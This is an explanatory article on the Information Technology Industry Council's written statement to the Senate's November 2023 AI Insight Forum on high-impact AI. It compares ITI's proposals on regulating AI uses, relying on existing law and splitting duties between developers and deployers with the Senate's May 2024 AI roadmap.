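# Jason Oxman and ITI on the Senate AI Insight Forums and the 2024 bipartisan AI roadmap

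## ITI, Jason Oxman and the Senate's AI forums

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a Washington trade association that lobbies governments on behalf of technology companies. On 1 November 2023 its president and chief executive, Jason Oxman, joined fifteen other people in a private meeting with senators about "high-impact" artificial intelligence. It was the fourth of nine AI Insight Forums, which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted that autumn with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich. The four senators, who made up the Senate's AI working group, published a 31-page policy roadmap in May 2024. The roadmap advises Senate committees on AI legislation and is not a bill.

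### Whom ITI represents

ITI dates from 1916 and counts Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel among its members, according to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a list of technology associations. *AI and the American Dream* (Flynn, 2026), an ITI senior vice president's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, put the membership at 80 companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers, application developers and frontier AI labs, which build the most capable models. In his written statement for the forum, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Oxman (2023) also listed network equipment and cybersecurity firms and said that AI was a priority for nearly all ITI members.

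ITI's broad membership has conflicting interests. Companies that sell AI models and companies that buy them each prefer that the other carry the duties when something goes wrong, and ITI represents both. It therefore takes positions that most members can accept, and those that disagree may leave. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left in September 2026. ITI had urged Congress to remove three export-control bills from the annual defence bill. One would make companies track their exported AI chips, another would give Congress time to review chip sales to adversary nations, and the third would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic supported all three. An ITI spokesperson attributed the departure to the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership", which still included Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. ITI's statements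 are therefore good evidence of what large technology companies as a group wanted from Congress, but weaker evidence of what any one company thought.

Oxman took over ITI from Dean Garfield at the end of February 2019 (Bryant, 2019, *ITI chooses another tech association leader as CEO*). He had run the Electronic Transactions Association, the payments industry's trade body, since 2012, and before that was a senior vice president at the Consumer Technology Association. A recent CEO Update biography, *Jason Oxman, Information Technology Industry Council*, still lists him as ITI's president and chief executive. He is the association's leading public voice, but others also speak for it. Rob Strayer, then ITI's executive vice president for global policy, testified on AI transparency at a public Senate hearing in September 2023, about seven weeks before Oxman's forum.

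Two other organisations at the forums are easy to confuse with ITI, though neither represented it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank whose staff attended three of the nine forums. The Consumer Technology Association, Oxman's former employer, sent its chief executive, Gary Shapiro, to the forum on privacy and liability.

### Why Schumer chose forums over hearings

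Schumer announced the forums on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript (CSIS, 2023). The speech had two parts, a framework for legislation and a process for writing it.

He called the framework SAFE Innovation. The letters stand for security, accountability, foundations and explainability:

- Security covered both foreign adversaries who might misuse AI and workers who might lose their jobs to it.
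- Accountability meant rules against harms such as racial bias in hiring or the exploitation of people with addictions, along with protection for the intellectual property of writers and musicians.
- By foundations Schumer meant democratic institutions, elections above all.
- Explainability was the demand that a user be able to learn, in simple terms, why a system gave the answer it did.

Schumer placed innovation above all four, calling it the "North Star". He also said that forcing companies to reveal their algorithms would stifle innovation and help adversaries. This was a very favorable starting point for ITI, an association of technology companies, but Schumer was equally firm that companies might not adopt safeguards on their own if their competitors did not have to.

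Schumer proposed the forums because he thought ordinary hearings were too slow for a technology that was changing so quickly, and too scattered for a field in which Congress had almost no legislative history. In a hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each senator then asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated points. He thought even the experts were unsure which questions policymakers should ask. He wanted people who disagreed to argue at one table, "doing years of work in a matter of months", while legislators listened. Committees would still hold hearings and draft any bills. Asked for a timetable, he said the process would take months but declined to set a deadline.

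Senator Chuck Schumer listed ten subjects for the forums in June 2023. He and his co-hosts rearranged them into nine meetings, the last of which was in December. Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, a running record for the news site Tech Policy Press, lists the subjects and attendees.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening discussion | 22 |
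| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact AI | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Democracy and elections | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

That makes 165 seats. Two people came twice (Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation), so the senators heard from 163 individuals. Industry was the largest group but not a majority. Of the 108 participants in the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The mix varied considerably between forums. About 60 percent of those at the first were prominent figures from technology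 companies. The last, on national security, included two civil liberties groups and one union, but the participants were mostly from technology and defence companies.

### The closed doors

Schumer invited all 100 senators to the first forum but excluded the public and the press, Fortune (2023) reported. More than 65 senators came. Those who were not hosts could question the participants only in writing.

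The complaints came from both parties. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat in Schumer's own leadership team, told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023) that the Senate could already use hearings, where senators ask "tough questions" and some witnesses testify under oath. She said that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that protected their near-monopolies, they should do it in public. Josh Hawley, a Republican, said the labour and civil rights guests were there to soften the look of an event built around chief executives. John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, called the format inefficient in NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, since committees were already holding hearings and drafting bills on the same subject.

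Outside groups objected to the guest list as well as the secrecy. The advocacy group Fight for the Future wanted more organisations representing Black, brown, disabled and queer people, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023), and more than 70 artists who work with generative AI wrote to Schumer asking for a voice. Schumer had also said at the end of his June speech, "We intend to be an open process," which his critics could use against him.

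Rounds gave the plainest defence of the closed doors, telling NBC News that they would prevent "grandstanding" for the cameras and let senators feel comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well. Schumer's reasoning was less direct. He had said in advance that the experts would talk to one another while senators and staff "just listen". VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* reported that remark and noted that he had not yet addressed shutting out the public. After the first forum, he presented candour as the benefit, praising the participants in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* because they "talked to each other unvarnished". On the Senate floor he responded to a different complaint by defending the balance of the guest list.

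Other senators were not concerned. Bernie Sanders, a critic of large corporations, saw nothing wrong with an exchange of ideas, and the Republican Ted Cruz called Warren's objection "odd". Young challenged the critics to name the experts they thought were missing.

The argument that privacy encouraged candour has some merit. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator who had expected little from the first forum, said afterwards that she had learned a lot, and Young was surprised by how little the participants disagreed. But Rounds' point about nervous senators is hard to reconcile with a rule that stopped most of them from speaking at all. The privacy also means that outsiders cannot trace which arguments, or whose, persuaded the four senators who later wrote the roadmap. This matters less for ITI than Warren's criticism would suggest, because Strayer had already set out much of the association's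 position in public testimony, though the public did not get to see Oxman defend it against people who disagreed.

Organisations could also lobby senators outside the forums. Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* cites figures from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks lobbying and campaign money, showing that the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 460 in 2023, the year of the forums. The count doesn't measure spending or influence, and it includes groups outside the AI industry, such as AARP, which represents older Americans. Oxman had a seat at a forum, but most of those 460 organisations did not. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and took part in the first forum, told Roll Call that industry groups used the discussions to push strongly for innovation rather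 than for protecting people whom the technology might marginalise.

### The fourth forum

The meeting on high-impact AI began at 3 pm on 1 November, a few hours after the workforce forum. Schumer's office described the subject as AI in finance and health care, and how the companies that build and use it could best limit harm. The senators spent the first half on risks and the second on opportunities.

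Oxman was the only trade association head among the participants. Seven others worked for companies: Google, Capital One, the online lender Upstart, the health records firm Epic, the analytics firm SAS, the AI platform Hugging Face and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police. Google was represented both by Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for responsible AI, and by ITI, of which it is a member. The participants also included some of the best-known critics of automated decision-making, among them Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm-auditing firm. The other academics were Julia Stoyanovich of New York University and Surya Mattu of Princeton. The remaining participants came from the National Fair Housing Alliance, the National Urban League, the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies and the Service Employees International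 Union.

Eight of the participants came from industry and eight from elsewhere. Stoyanovich told Miller that she had been unhappy with the first forum's balance and was glad that later ones had included more diverse voices. However, several people in the room told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive, got a notable share of the speaking time, partly because the loose format let people speak more freely than a hearing would. He described how his software had been used to identify Russian soldiers in Ukraine and to track child predators. A labour leader replied that facial recognition had also been used to watch workers and unmask protesters.

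With two hours for sixteen people, each could speak for at most seven and a half minutes on average. Representatives of financial firms dwelt on what AI does for banking, and Dominique Harrison of the Joint Center wanted to respond that some lending algorithms treat communities of color unfairly, but she did not get another turn. Asked what else the forum should have covered, Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, replied "EVERYTHING" and then named data and consent in particular. Narayanan used his time to make the more basic point that some products, such as software that scores job candidates from video, may not work for anyone, which is a separate problem from working worse for some groups.

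President Biden had signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI two days earlier. Stoyanovich had worried that it would take over the discussion, but said it had no effect because the order was general and the participants were discussing concrete cases.

### What survives of Oxman's part, and the terms he used

The Senate published no transcript of the forum. Miller interviewed several participants, but her account includes nothing that Oxman said. The main evidence of ITI's part is therefore its four-page written statement, which asked Congress to regulate particular risky uses of AI rather than the technology as a whole. The statement reliably shows what ITI wanted senators to read, but not which points Oxman emphasized aloud or how he answered Narayanan or O'Neil if they challenged him.

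Much of the statement depends on a few terms common in American AI policy. A **risk-based approach** is regulation that imposes more duties on uses of AI that could cause more harm, so software for screening loan applicants would carry more obligations than software for sorting holiday photographs. Screening loan applicants is a **high-impact use**, one that can cause serious harm or affect a person's rights or access to goods and services.

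A **foundation model** is a general AI model that companies use to build other products. Its **developer** is the company that builds it. Its **deployer** is the organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that decides what to use it for and puts it into operation.

The **NIST AI Risk Management Framework** is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, on finding and managing the risks of AI systems. A **gap analysis** is a review of which AI harms existing law already covers, done before Congress writes new law.

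In the wider debate in Congress, **licensing** means that a company needs government permission before it builds or releases certain AI models. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a federal agency to issue such licences, and after the first forum Schumer said that "no consensus emerged yet" on the idea, as Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) reported. **Preemption** means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, so a company would follow one national rule instead of the dozens it might otherwise face.

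## What ITI asked the Senate for in autumn 2023

Oxman told the senators that Congress should regulate high-impact uses of AI instead of whole technologies or industries, check what existing law covers before adding to it, and divide legal duties between the developers of AI models and the organisations that deploy them. He wrote that the government's role should be "limited to addressing critical risks in specific use cases".

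Two of his colleagues explained the same position at greater length that autumn. Strayer (2023) presented it to a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 12 September in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Courtney Lang, an ITI vice president, presented it to a House subcommittee on 14 November in *Leveraging AI to Enhance American Communications* (Lang, 2023). All three texts share whole passages.

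### Regulating uses instead of technologies

Oxman's proposed definition of high-impact AI covers uses in which the system's decision could cause harm or materially affect someone's access to goods and services, along with other matters that put fundamental rights at significant risk. A rule covering every use of a model, or every bank, would also burden many harmless uses, such as tidying up staff emails.

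The definition doesn't specify how serious or likely the harm must be, so it could cover far more software than ITI probably intended. It also refers to the outcome of an AI system's decision, but many tools only produce a score or recommendation for a person to act on. A company could argue that the person made the decision.

Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, described a case of this kind in *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI* (Narayanan, 2023). Toronto used an AI tool to predict when a public beach would be safe for swimming. The water was unsafe on most of the days when the city declared it safe. The vendor had not intended the tool to be used on its own, but city officials never questioned its recommendations. Strayer had better wording for such cases. He wanted companies to tell people when AI plays "a significant role in decision-making", whoever makes the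 final decision.

Oxman wanted a narrower rule for critical infrastructure because he worried that existing US statutes could lead Congress to label entire sectors high-risk by accident. He proposed covering only AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. This would cover software that shuts a gas valve when the pressure rises, but not the gas company's billing software.

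Lang explained that a broader label would make it harder for operators to use AI for low-risk jobs. But she was speaking about telecommunications, which is missing from Oxman's list, and she acknowledged that an AI failure in a network could have "widespread consequences". Such a failure might still count as harm under Oxman's general definition. His special rule for infrastructure would not cover it, though, and some of ITI's members make network equipment.

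In a footnote, Oxman advised Congress to write the law in terms of "risk" instead of "impact", although the forum was titled "High Impact AI". He wanted American law to match foreign legislation that was then close to passing, so that companies could follow similar rules in different markets. He didn't name the legislation, but he almost certainly meant the European Union's AI Act. His wording on infrastructure is nearly identical to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for that act. The choice of word could matter in practice because "risk", unlike "impact", usually takes account of how likely an outcome is as well as how bad it would be, which gives a company more room to argue that a dangerous use is safe enough.

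### Existing law first

Oxman wanted Congress to look first at how companies were using the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and then to check existing law for gaps. He feared that conflicting layers of regulation would slow companies down. Strayer took the stricter view that new legislation made sense only for a specific harm that existing law did not adequately cover.

Oxman listed the laws he had in mind, and the harms they might address:

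- Copyright law, for the use of protected works as training data and for rights in what AI produces.
- The Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, for misrepresentation and harmful content.
- Product liability law, for physical injuries from products that contain AI.
- The First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, for disputes over AI-generated content and free expression. Section 230 shields online services from liability for what their users post.
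- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, and related laws, for bias.
- Privacy laws for particular sectors, such as the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers medical records.

Not all of these protect the public from AI. The First Amendment and Section 230 mostly limit what governments and injured people can do about harmful content. It was also unclear whether Section 230 applied to AI-generated text, and Miller reported that many participants in the sixth forum thought it should not. Oxman also left out some laws that would have helped his case. Finance was one of the forum's two main subjects, but he did not name the Fair Credit Reporting Act or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Narayanan cited as notable examples of federal laws that require an explanation when someone is refused credit.

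At least one of the hosts, Senator Todd Young, already agreed with ITI about existing law. At Strayer's hearing, he told the witnesses that the test for every concern about AI should be whether existing law already deals with it (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The experts he had consulted had led him to think that it would in "the vast majority" of cases. Young later helped write the roadmap, so any resemblance between it and ITI's position does not prove that Oxman persuaded anyone.

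Oxman gave two examples of existing regulation that he said worked. For one, he said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already regulating AI in medical devices "effectively". The FDA checks that the devices it reviews are safe and effective before companies release them, and manufacturers must then track their products and report injuries and malfunctions. But Oxman gave little evidence that this system worked well for AI. His footnote cites December 2016 FDA guidance on enforcement decisions about medical devices in general, rather than an evaluation of how the agency had handled AI.

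His other example was SR 11-7, 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risk that their statistical models are wrong or that staff misuse them. Oxman said banks using AI for predictions could follow it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the same new guidance. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the change also ended separate 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

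The new guidance does not cover generative AI, or agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). Regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term from an October executive order. The framework covers subjects including testing, vendors and human oversight, and the OCC uses it to tell examiners to pay more attention to uses whose failure would do more damage. But the framework is advice to examiners and does not require banks to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

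These changes support part of Oxman's argument, because regulators updated their approach without a new law from Congress. They also reveal a weakness in it. Regulators can withdraw guidance without a vote, and for more than six months the model-risk guidance for banks left out the kind of AI that had set off the debate in Congress. A gap analysis made in 2023 would have been wrong about banking by the spring of 2026.

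### Dividing duties between developers and deployers

Oxman's third recommendation is based on the different knowledge that developers and deployers have. A developer chooses the training data and tests the model, so it is in the best position to manage faults in the model itself, but it often doesn't know what customers will use the model for. A deployer does know, and can judge the risks of a particular use "when equipped with necessary information from developers".

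Oxman did not say the law should make developers supply that information. Lang came closer, saying that a developer should tell the deployer about a model's abilities, limits and known risks, and what it has done to reduce those risks. Strayer supported sharing information but opposed any requirement to reveal source code or sensitive intellectual property. He wanted the deployer to be responsible for telling consumers about AI, and the developer to make sure its terms of sale did not forbid this.

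A deployer could be left with a duty it can't carry out if the developer doesn't provide information. Bank regulators have faced this problem. According to Orrick, the principles in the 2026 guidance still apply when a bank can't validate a vendor's model or get information from its developer. This gives banks a reason to demand information before they buy, but a small bank may have little power to insist.

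BSA, which represents business software companies, was less cautious than ITI. Like ITI, it wanted different duties for developers and deployers, but it wanted Congress to impose them soon. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, testified beside Strayer and, according to Hendrix's transcript, called NIST's voluntary framework insufficient. She asked for a law requiring companies to assess high-risk uses of AI for the harm they might do and how to prevent it, a review known as an impact assessment. ITI thought this premature. Lang said it was reasonable to expect some basic precautions in high-risk settings, but objected to an earlier privacy bill that would have required impact assessments for potentially all algorithms. She said the technical standards for judging bias were not ready.

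### A diagnostic tool in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for tumours in chest scans. A medical software company made it by adapting a foundation model from an AI lab.

The lab is the developer. It would test the model's general abilities and record its limits, perhaps without knowing that anyone would use the model on chest scans. The hospital seems to be the deployer, since it decides to use the software on patients. It would check how well the software works with its own scanners and patients, and decide whether a radiologist must confirm each result.

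Oxman described only two roles, and the software company does not clearly fit either. In an example from Lang, a security company that puts a foundation model into its own product is the deployer, and it should adapt the model and assess the risks. By that reasoning, the software company is the deployer and the hospital is its customer. Oxman did not make clear who has to test the finished product on a large number of scans. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, raised a similar problem about liability at the sixth forum. He told Miller that different companies might supply the data, the model and the application, and that most participants would assign responsibility to the company best placed to prevent the harm.

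Existing law answers much of the question. If the software counts as a medical device, the company that makes it must satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective, and must report problems later. HIPAA protects the patients' records. If the software misses a tumour and the patient is physically harmed as a result, the patient may have a product liability claim. This is a good example for ITI because medical-device law gives clear duties to the software's maker, which Oxman's two categories leave out. However, federal law does not treat all hospital software as a medical device, and some tools that only advise doctors do not go through FDA review.

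Hospitals have also bought tools that performed badly. Narayanan described software from Epic, the health records firm, meant to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic claimed an accuracy of 76 to 83 percent. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers put the figure at 63 percent, on a measure where guessing scores 50. The hospitals had not challenged Epic's figures, perhaps because they could not check them. A division of duties between developers and deployers works only if deployers can and do check what developers tell them.

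ITI's approach is harder to apply to a case involving the health company Optum, which sold software that predicted how much patients would cost to treat. Hospitals used it to decide who should get extra care. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, the software gave them lower priority than white patients who were equally ill. As Narayanan told it, the hospitals blamed Optum, and Optum replied that its software had predicted costs accurately, as designed. Under Oxman's scheme, Optum could argue that its model worked and the hospitals had used it for the wrong purpose, while the hospitals could argue that Optum should have warned them. Both arguments are plausible, and a patient who missed out on care would have to wait while the two sides settled the dispute.

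Epic's and Optum's products were conventional predictive tools, which usually rely on fairly simple statistics. Narayanan said such tools make most of the automated decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and medicine. Oxman, however, defined a developer as the company that produces a foundation model, so his third recommendation, taken literally, would not apply to the makers of much of the high-impact AI already in use in 2023. Congress could easily fix this with a broader definition, but the omission matters because high-impact AI was the subject of the forum.

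### Research money and standards

ITI proposed more research to address the difficulty of testing AI. Strayer asked the Senate to give innovation and investment at least as much attention as accountability. He praised the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and authorises spending on research. He expected companies to pay for most AI research, with help from tax policy, while the government paid for basic science and for work that companies neglected. In particular, he wanted technologies that protect privacy and better ways to measure AI models' performance. He said better measurement would make risk management "more concrete and objective". He also wanted the government to support apprenticeships and retraining.

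He warned that heavy regulation would drive research out of the United States. He said companies could leave more easily because models were freely available and computing costs were falling by an estimated 70 percent a year. This is a reason to be careful with regulation, but it applies less to the uses that concerned the forum, because an American hospital or employer can't avoid a law about its own patients or applicants by using a developer in another country.

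Oxman said very little about research money. He mentioned government support for investment only when summarizing Strayer's testimony, though he concluded with a general hope that legislation would encourage investment in the United States. None of his three recommendations was for funding. Even Strayer left the subject to his written testimony and, according to Hendrix's transcript, spent most of his opening statement on international competition, public trust and accountability. This probably reflects the subjects of the two meetings. Two weeks after Oxman's forum, Lang asked more specifically for federal money to develop tests and for the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to shared computing power and data.

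Strayer also wanted Congress to look at international standards before it wrote new rules, and pointed to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard then in preparation for how an organisation should manage AI. He argued that regulation could not work effectively without agreed ways to measure and evaluate models, and that American rules that differed from international standards would hurt companies trying to sell abroad. Much of this is true, since a law that requires "accurate" software means little until someone decides how to measure accuracy. But it could also justify a long delay, because standards bodies work slowly and companies have little reason to hurry if no law depends on the result.

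Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a different approach at the same hearing. According to Hendrix's transcript, he asked Congress to direct NIST to write standards for areas such as health care and recruiting. He also asked Congress to require a validation report for any AI system that organisations use in those areas, which would give the people writing the standards a reason to finish them.

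### A hiring tool that may not work for anyone

An employer buys software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. It rejects the people with low scores before any manager sees them. Suppose the scores have nothing to do with how well people would do the job, but the software is equally useless for every race and sex.

Narayanan wrote that there did not appear to be any peer-reviewed evidence that any automated hiring tool worked. Researchers had audited two of the leading tools for bias, but the audits deliberately did not cover whether the tools predicted anything useful. He suggested that Congress make vendors disclose how well their products perform, and that it consider minimum performance requirements for products used in especially important decisions.

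The software would probably count as high-impact under Oxman's definition, because losing the chance of a job is a harm. But most of the laws on his list would not help the applicants, because they have suffered no physical injury and the case does not involve copyright, medical records or online speech.

Title VII is more relevant, but it deals with discrimination. If the software rejected far more women than men, the employer would have to show that the scores were related to the job, and it could not. If the software rejected men and women of every race at the same rate, the employer would not have to show this. Even if rejection rates differ between groups, federal agencies might not pursue the case, because President Trump told them in April 2025 to give low priority to discrimination claims based on unequal results, but applicants can still sue on their own.

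The Federal Trade Commission Act is the best candidate. If the vendor told employers without evidence that its software could identify good workers, the commission could treat the claim as deceptive. But the commission would first have to find out that the software didn't work. Narayanan explained that testing this is difficult, partly because of "data leakage", in which information about the right answers slips into the training data and makes a tool look better than it is. Vendors may also promise full automation in their sales pitch and then point to fine print that says a person should check the results. A vendor that made only vague promises, or was honest about its poor results, might not have deceived anyone.

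So the laws on Oxman's list could be used against a dishonest vendor or a discriminatory tool, but not reliably against a useless one. Employers are generally free to choose workers by a bad method as long as it doesn't discriminate illegally.

ITI could best reply that its approach allows for this. Strayer accepted new legislation where existing law is insufficient, and a review that found no protection against useless hiring software could lead to a narrow law about it. Narayanan did not want a new regulator either. He thought existing agencies could carry out all his recommendations, and that their knowledge of particular industries would lead to better rules. He also agreed with ITI that good auditing is hard and that NIST could help develop it. ITI could add that employers don't want to pay for software that picks the wrong people, and that a minimum score would be arbitrary until researchers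 agree on what to measure.

This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the point about employers is weak. An employer rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so it may not notice that the software is useless. ITI also did not identify this gap. Strayer called the lack of a general federal privacy law an "undeniable" gap, and Oxman named none. None of the three ITI witnesses asked for a requirement to publish test results, like the validation reports that Krishnan proposed, although it would fit ITI's own principles and would not set a minimum score.

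## The May 2024 roadmap, research funding and ITI's response

Schumer and his three colleagues published their roadmap on 15 May 2024, six months after Oxman's forum. Its title begins *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, and its first chapter is on innovation. In most of their recommendations, the senators asked committees to "consider" or "explore" a subject or "develop legislation" on it, and left the details to the committees, but they were more specific about spending.

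### The $32 billion target

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, as the four senators called themselves, wanted federal spending on AI innovation outside defence to reach at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible". They asked the Appropriations Committee to help write an emergency spending measure to close the gap between that figure and current budgets. They set no target for defence, but according to Roll Call, Schumer said a similar amount could be spent on it.

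According to FedScoop, the senators took the $32 billion figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel from industry and academia that reported to the president and Congress in 2021. The commission had proposed doubling non-defence spending on AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The target was very ambitious, given that the entire budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computing research at American universities, was about $9 billion in 2024.

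The senators did not explain why a figure from before ChatGPT was still the right one, or how they would divide the money. Their priorities included:

- research at agencies such as the NSF, NASA and the National Institutes of Health, on subjects from robotics to making AI systems explainable;
- programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had authorised but not fully funded;
- the design and manufacture of advanced AI chips;
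- AI testing at NIST, including its new AI Safety Institute, and overdue repairs to NIST's buildings;
- better government computer systems, and cybersecurity grants for local election offices.

Much of this matched what Strayer had requested in September 2023. But the $32 billion also covered new government computers and election grants, so it would have funded less AI research than the commission intended.

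The senators also asked Congress to pass and fund the CREATE AI Act, which would provide shared computing power and data through a National AI Research Resource. University researchers often can't afford the computing power that large AI models require, which makes it hard for them to build such models or check companies' claims about them. The senators wanted researchers in all 50 states to have access to the resource.

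ITI had supported this idea before the forums began. In July 2023 it joined BSA, TechNet (an association of technology executives) and the US Chamber of Commerce's technology group in signing a letter that asked Congress to authorise the resource. IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, also signed the letter and published it. Lang repeated the request that November.

### Existing law, liability and privacy

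The senators agreed with Oxman that Congress should look at existing law first. They wrote that consumer protection and civil rights laws need to "consistently and effectively apply" to AI, and encouraged committees to look for gaps and draft legislation to fill them. They also supported part of a bill that would order a gap analysis of financial regulation.

They were stricter than Oxman about systems that nobody can explain. They wrote that an opaque automated system "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of how it works. They wanted any new legislation to give regulators access to the information they need to enforce existing law. If necessary, it should also impose "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses", such as testing or explanations.

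Such a requirement could help applicants whom an employer rejects using hiring software that does not discriminate but is useless. A committee could require the vendor to test whether the software's scores predict job performance. However, the senators did not define a high-risk use or explain when such a requirement would be necessary, so a committee could also choose not to act on the passage.

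The senators were just as open-ended about liability. They asked committees to consider whether the law needed new or clearer standards to hold developers and deployers accountable for harm to consumers, and to hold end users accountable for harm they cause. This list includes both roles in Oxman's proposal, but the senators did not suggest which company should have which duties, so the hospitals and the software company in the Optum case could each still have blamed the other.

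The senators were firmer on privacy, supporting "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" that would cover consent, security, consumers' rights over their data, limits on how much data companies collect, and data brokers, which buy and sell personal information. Strayer had also pointed to the lack of such a law. He wanted research into technologies that protect privacy, and the senators encouraged incentives for it.

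### Testing models before release

The senators differed most from ITI over what should trigger regulation. Oxman wanted legal duties to depend on how people use AI. The senators noted that forum participants had proposed several approaches, including rules based on use and on the computing power that goes into a model. They encouraged committees to consider rules based on a model's capabilities.

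Under a use-based rule, legal duties for a general AI model with extensive chemistry capabilities might begin when a hospital uses it to choose drug doses. Under a capability-based rule, the developer might have duties as soon as tests show that the model can help someone make a nerve agent, even if no customer intends to use it that way. A capability-based rule would affect the ITI members that build the most capable models, and it conflicts with Oxman's approach.

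The senators wanted the rules to protect these companies' proprietary information, as Strayer had requested, and to leave room for innovation. They encouraged but did not require companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that fail industry standards. They asked committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation before release. They also suggested using temporary substitutes when tests can't measure a model's capabilities directly. Computing power is an obvious candidate, but a rule based on it would regulate the technology itself, an approach ITI opposed.

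### How the roadmap compares with ITI's requests

In the table, "met" means that the senators recommended what ITI had requested, whether or not Congress acted on it.

| ITI's request in 2023 | Made by | The senators' recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate high-impact uses instead of whole technologies | Oxman | Case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses, but also rules based on models' capabilities | Partly met |
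| Study how companies use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Oxman | None | Not addressed |
| Check existing law for gaps | Oxman | Committees should look for gaps and fill them as needed | Met |
| Divide duties between developers and deployers | Oxman | Committees should consider the liability of both | Partly met |
| Limit critical infrastructure rules to safety components | Oxman | Standards for AI in infrastructure, with no such limit | Not addressed |
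| Pass the CREATE AI Act | Lang | Pass and fund it | Met |
| Fund the development of AI tests | Lang | Fund testing and evaluation at NIST | Met |
| Fill the gap in federal privacy law | Strayer | Pass a comprehensive privacy law | Met |
| Look at international standards before writing rules | Strayer | Develop standard tests, with no instruction to look abroad first | Partly met |

ITI got more of what it wanted from the roadmap on research and privacy than on the design of regulation. Oxman's three main recommendations all concerned the design of regulation, and only his request for a gap analysis clearly succeeded.

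Even where ITI and the senators agreed, ITI may not have influenced them, because their own bills already contained the same ideas. Heinrich, Young and Rounds had sponsored the CREATE AI Act in July 2023, more than three months before Oxman's forum. Members of the working group had also introduced the bill with the financial gap analysis in October. ITI may still have strengthened the senators' views.

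### ITI and the other trade associations

No public statement by ITI on the roadmap from May 2024 has come to light, though it may have issued one. Later that year, ITI lobbied for some of the senators' proposals. In October, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), an advocacy group, led a letter asking Congress to write the AI Safety Institute's work at NIST into law before the end of the year, with "the accompanying necessary resources". They argued that other countries might otherwise write the rules for AI. Amazon joined them in another letter that year asking the Senate to support the institute.

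These letters are in some tension with Oxman's emphasis on specific uses, because the institute was set up to evaluate advanced models themselves. But its testing was voluntary, so ITI could support it without accepting that the government should be able to block a model's release. A public institute could also give companies one respected set of tests instead of many competing ones.

Three other associations responded publicly to the roadmap. Victoria Espinel, the head of BSA, told Roll Call that the roadmap placed "a welcome focus on promoting innovation", and she welcomed its call for a privacy law. But BSA referred to "outstanding issues" in the roadmap and offered proposals for resolving them. This fits BSA's earlier request for a law requiring impact assessments, which the senators did not recommend.

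Linda Moore, TechNet's president, emphasised American leadership in AI investment and development. In TechNet's statement, she also called dealing with AI's "genuine risks" crucial to its progress and supported the CREATE AI Act.

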